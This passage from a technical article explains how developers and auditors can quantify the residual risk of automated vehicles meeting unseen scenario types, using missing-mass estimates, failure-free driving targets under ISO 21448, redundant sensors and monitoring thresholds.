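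The car can also cause harm in recorded types. They make up almost all of the 360 segments an hour, so to keep harm from them below once in ten million hours as well, the chance of harm per segment must be below one in 3.6 billion. If the car were about 830 times as dangerous in an unseen type as in a recorded one, the two groups would cause equal harm. A developer who concentrates on reducing the missing mass could therefore overlook half the risk or more.

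### What evidence could support 2.3 in ten million?

Dividing the risk saves driving only if the engineer has evidence about h_U other than a record of harmless encounters. By the rule of three, such a record would need about 13 million independent encounters with unseen types, none of them harmful. At one every 2.3 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. If those hours passed without harm, they would also show, with the same confidence, that the whole vehicle meets the target, without sorting encounters into types. A smaller missing mass doesn't reduce the hours needed, because the allowable harm per encounter is higher but encounters are rarer in the same proportion.

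One option is to divide the harm into steps. Werling and colleagues multiply the rate of a scenario by the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, the probability that this leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. If each of these three probabilities is one in 100 for unseen types, their product is one in a million, which is still about four times too high. Crash statistics can help estimate the last probability, but the first of the three depends on how the car reacts to situations it has never encountered.

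The engineer can test this reaction by retraining the software without one of the 23 rare types, testing it on the omitted recordings, and repeating this for each type. If the software handles all 23, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such types is 12%. At 0.43 encounters an hour, that limit allows a failure as often as every 19 hours. Not every failure causes harm, but the remaining steps would have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 500,000. The test also assumes that the unseen types are no harder than the rare types that appeared.

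Redundant sensors can reduce the evidence needed much further. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that the car doesn't brake is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

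With the same few misses in 7,000 encounters, the estimate would fall to about 2.2 in ten million. The engineer could collect 7,000 encounters with unseen types in about 16,000 hours instead of 30 million. But nearly all of this reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If two sensors both missed one unfamiliar object in a million, that alone would exceed the permitted figure fourfold. One would also most expect a camera, a radar and a lidar to fail together on unfamiliar objects.

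Simulation can produce millions of encounters, but someone has to think of them first, and the simulator has to be accurate enough. Zhao and colleagues propose testing its accuracy by comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios contain 17 near misses, and the developer improves the simulator until its near-miss rate is within two percentage points of the real one, with 95% confidence. After 50,000 more simulated scenarios, the interval for the real rate is 0.7% to 5.0%, at 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0% at 95% confidence, so the simulations added almost nothing. An accuracy of two percentage points is also too coarse to support a probability of 2.3 in ten million.

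It may be more practical for the car to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously. *Blind-Spot Mass* connects its measure to when a system should abstain from acting. If the car recognised 99% of unseen types and its cautious response never caused harm, the permitted rate of harm in the remaining encounters would rise to 2.3 in 100,000. The engineer could support the 99% figure with 300 encounters, all recognised. This would take about 700 hours of driving, and people would have to check which segments were new. It would be harder to show that the cautious response is safe, because a car that brakes sharply every 2.3 hours may cause more harm than the unfamiliar types would have.

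### Weighting by severity

So far, harm has meant a severe injury. To include other outcomes, the engineer can give each type a weight wⱼ, the expected harm per encounter, which combines how often the car causes harm and how bad it is. The risk per segment is then

Σ wⱼ × pⱼ

over all types, seen and unseen. Werling and colleagues avoid a single scale. They set separate limits for injuries that are light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal, so nobody has to decide how many light injuries equal one death.

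The engineer can estimate the weight of a recorded type from simulations and accident statistics, but has nothing to simulate for an unseen type. The engineer might instead extend the Good–Turing formula by adding up the weights of the 12 singletons and dividing by 10,000. This estimate is right on average over many datasets, for the same reason that f1/n is, but it can be badly wrong for the one dataset the engineer has.

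Suppose each singleton has a weight of one severe injury per 100 million encounters. The formula then gives an estimate of about one severe injury from unseen types every 230 million hours, well within the target. Now suppose one unseen type has a probability of one in a million, and the car severely injures someone once in every 100 encounters with it. That type alone would cause a severe injury about every 280,000 hours, 36 times as often as the target allows. It would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing mass, and 99% of datasets with 10,000 segments would not contain it.

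The engineer can still calculate an upper limit by multiplying the missing mass by the largest weight any unseen type could have. But that weight has to come from physical or design limits, not from the recordings. BMW's system, for example, drives at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, which limits how severe most collisions can be.

### Driving without a failure

A developer can also test the finished vehicle in ordinary driving and count its failures, without defining any types. ISO 21448 calls the amount of testing needed to show that a vehicle meets its acceptance criterion a validation target. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how the standard calculates it. If A is the highest acceptable rate of failure and α the permitted chance of passing a vehicle that exceeds it, the vehicle has to drive

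−ln(α) / A

without a failure. For 95% confidence, this is the rule of three.

The standard's example is an emergency braking system that must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers had one such collision every 500,000 kilometres, the system would have to drive 1.5 million kilometres without a false alarm at 95% confidence and 2.3 million at 99%. At 67%, the level Betschinske and colleagues report from the standard, about 550,000 kilometres would be enough. The standard doesn't require a particular confidence level, so an auditor has to check which one the developer chose.

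This kind of test automatically includes unseen types in proportion to how often they occur, and it also reveals failures in familiar types. The test driving must still represent later use. The main drawback is the amount of driving required. For driver-assistance systems, where a driver can step in, Werling and colleagues mention an acceptable rate of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, which 3,000 hours of driving can confirm. Confirming a limit of one severe injury in ten million hours takes 30 million hours, or about 30 years for a fleet that drives a million segments a day.

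If a failure occurs, the developer can't extend the test until the results improve, because that gives an unsafe vehicle more chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the developer may have to modify the system and must start a new test. Software changes can also make earlier results unrepresentative.

They assessed ten ways to reduce the driving and found that all had gaps or lacked practical guidance, and that none could fully replace road tests. One method counts dangerous behaviour instead of injuries. If one in 100 cases of dangerous behaviour leads to a severe injury, the developer only has to show that such behaviour occurs less than once in 100,000 hours. That takes 300,000 hours of driving, or about three and a half months for the same fleet. But the developer will have estimated this ratio from known types, and it must also hold in unseen ones.

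A developer can also cut the required driving by about a third by using Jeffreys' prior, a common Bayesian starting assumption, despite having learned nothing new about the vehicle. Until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge, Betschinske and colleagues recommend an evenly spread prior, which gives the same requirement as the formula above.

### Why scenario tests need probabilities

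Developers usually combine road tests with tests of individual scenario types. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how they can divide an overall acceptance criterion into validation targets for each class of scenario, with required levels of coverage and confidence. However, Betschinske and colleagues found no specific coverage thresholds in the literature. This approach also sets no target for a class of scenario that nobody has listed.

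ISO 21448 doesn't settle how to add up the results. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and validation strategy allow purely qualitative assessments of risk. They also criticise its numerical example for following only one path from dangerous behaviour to harm. In their own example, a sheet of ice falls from a truck and hits the automated car. The car may have followed too closely because it couldn't see the ice on the truck's roof, or it may have swerved dangerously once the ice fell. The total risk has to include both paths.

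Putze and colleagues add up the probabilities of all identified paths to harm, and can do so separately for each level of severity. They state that the sum is an upper limit on the harm only if no harm arises in any other way. An engineer who can't assume this needs to add a term for unidentified paths. If the partition separates the relevant triggering conditions, the missing mass can give an upper limit on how often the car will meet an unidentified one. It can't show how the car will behave or how badly someone will be hurt.

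Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that scenario-based testing needs a statistical foundation. Even when tests cover 100% of a list of scenarios, the probability of a crash remains unknown, because coverage doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer either, since fixing many faults that rarely cause failures may help less than fixing one that often does. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average.

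They also show that neither kind of testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose the engineer can run 6,000 tests, and the car has one fault, which affects 1% of the situations within a single type. The engineer can either run 100 tests on each of the 60 types or draw all 6,000 at random from ordinary driving:

| Where the fault lies | 100 tests per type | 6,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
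| A type that makes up 0.04% of driving | 63% chance of finding it | 2% |
| A type that makes up 20% of driving | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| An unseen type | 0% | small, but above zero |

The equal split tests rare types on the list better but does nothing for types outside it. Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to weight the test results by each type's probability, as in their formula for the failure rate. The missing mass is then the share of the total that the tests cannot reach. Even if the car handled all 60 types perfectly, the engineer would have to assume that it fails every time in the other 0.12%. The tests alone would support only the claim that the car fails no more than about once every 2.3 hours.

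### Is a completeness figure misleading?

Some safety specialists doubt that developers can ever find enough of the unknown scenarios. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that, if triggering events have a heavy tail, discovering enough of them for high confidence may be too expensive, even when all available evidence suggests that the vehicle is safe enough. Werling and colleagues know of no hazard identification method that can be called complete. These doubts can easily lead to the view that the world is open and that any percentage for completeness is therefore misleading.

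"Open" can mean two things. If it means the list of types never ends, the objection rules out estimating the total number of types but not the missing mass, as the power laws showed. If it means new things keep appearing, the objection is correct, and an estimate of the missing mass needs a date and a plan for checking it.

A percentage can also mislead. "The dataset covers 99.88% of driving" makes the job sound nearly finished, so a developer should instead report how often a car will meet an unseen type. A harder objection to answer is that the developer chose how to divide driving into types and may have merged some to make unseen types seem rarer.

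Others reply that safety requires a tolerable residual risk, not completeness. Regulators take this view too. The European Union's approval rules for automated vehicles let an authority approve a system whose residual risk it considers acceptable, while the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre aims for "sufficient coverage" of driving situations. It also describes adding up the residual risks of all scenarios that explicit requirements don't cover and comparing the total with a threshold.

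de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, show what such a threshold could look like. A UN regulation forbids automated lane-keeping systems to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". They call a scenario reasonably foreseeable if a car meets it more often than a chosen rate. Suppose a car experiences ten cut-ins an hour and the threshold is once in 1,000 hours. The developer then has to consider a range of speeds and distances that includes 99.99% of cut-ins. The rest may still happen, but everyone knows how often to expect them.

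This makes the tolerated gap explicit, but only for one category at a time. With 100 categories, the car could meet a scenario outside the ranges every ten hours, and the calculation doesn't cover categories missing from the list. A target for the missing mass covers all categories together, including the unlisted ones. In either case, accepting a residual risk requires some evidence about harm as well as frequency, and for unseen types the evidence about harm is the weakest part of the argument.

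A bound can be worse than no bound if its assumptions are false, even when they are stated. For example, treating single video frames as independent gave an upper limit 300 times below the better estimate. Publishing the assumptions helps only if someone can check them. An auditor can inspect the partition and the counts, and can partly test for dependence, but can't check in advance whether next year's roads will resemble this year's. A developer without a bound can still support a safety case with failure-free driving, redundant sensors and monitoring.

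Even so, the estimate is worth including because it can expose a weak safety case. If a developer argues that a car needs no plan for unfamiliar situations because the recordings contain everything it will meet, 12 singletons are strong evidence against that claim. If the missing mass is 5%, tests of known types leave 5% of driving unexamined. A low missing mass can't show that a car is safe, but the developer can use it to work out how reliable the car has to be in situations the recordings missed.

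### What an auditor should ask to see

The auditor should first check that the developer fixed the partition before counting. The sorting software must also be able to label a segment as new.

The sampling plan should state which roads, seasons and drivers the recordings cover, whether recordings were saved only when a trigger fired, and how the mix compares with the driving expected in service. If engineers saved some recordings because they looked unusual, the plan should explain how the estimate excludes or corrects for them.

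The auditor should then ask how many types were seen once and how many twice, and ask for the recordings themselves. Watching the recordings of all 12 types seen once takes two minutes and would reveal any ordinary situations with the wrong label. The auditor should also check a random sample of the common types, because mislabelled segments there could hide new types.

The developer should report an interval and explain how it was calculated. The rest of the safety case should use the upper limit, not the estimate. Using the upper limit of 0.34% instead of the estimate of 0.12% reduces the permitted harm per encounter by almost two-thirds, which is enough to invalidate an argument that only just worked with the estimate.

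To show the effect of dependence, the developer should also report the estimates from holding out whole drives and whole cities. If the vehicle will operate in a new city, the developer should use the engineer's 1.5% in the safety case and warn that it comes from only five cities.

Finally, the safety case should state what would make the developer revise the estimate, including a new region, a change to the partition, or a software update that changes which situations the car treats alike. The developer should also revise it when the number of segments of unseen types in a sample passes a threshold. If the safety case assumes a missing mass of at most 0.21%, a random sample of 36,000 segments from the vehicles in service should contain on average at most about 76 such segments. If the segments are independent, a count above 90 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The safety case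 should name the person who has to act when the count passes 90 and say whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime. Werling and colleagues, for example, describe temporarily deactivating the system on certain stretches of road.
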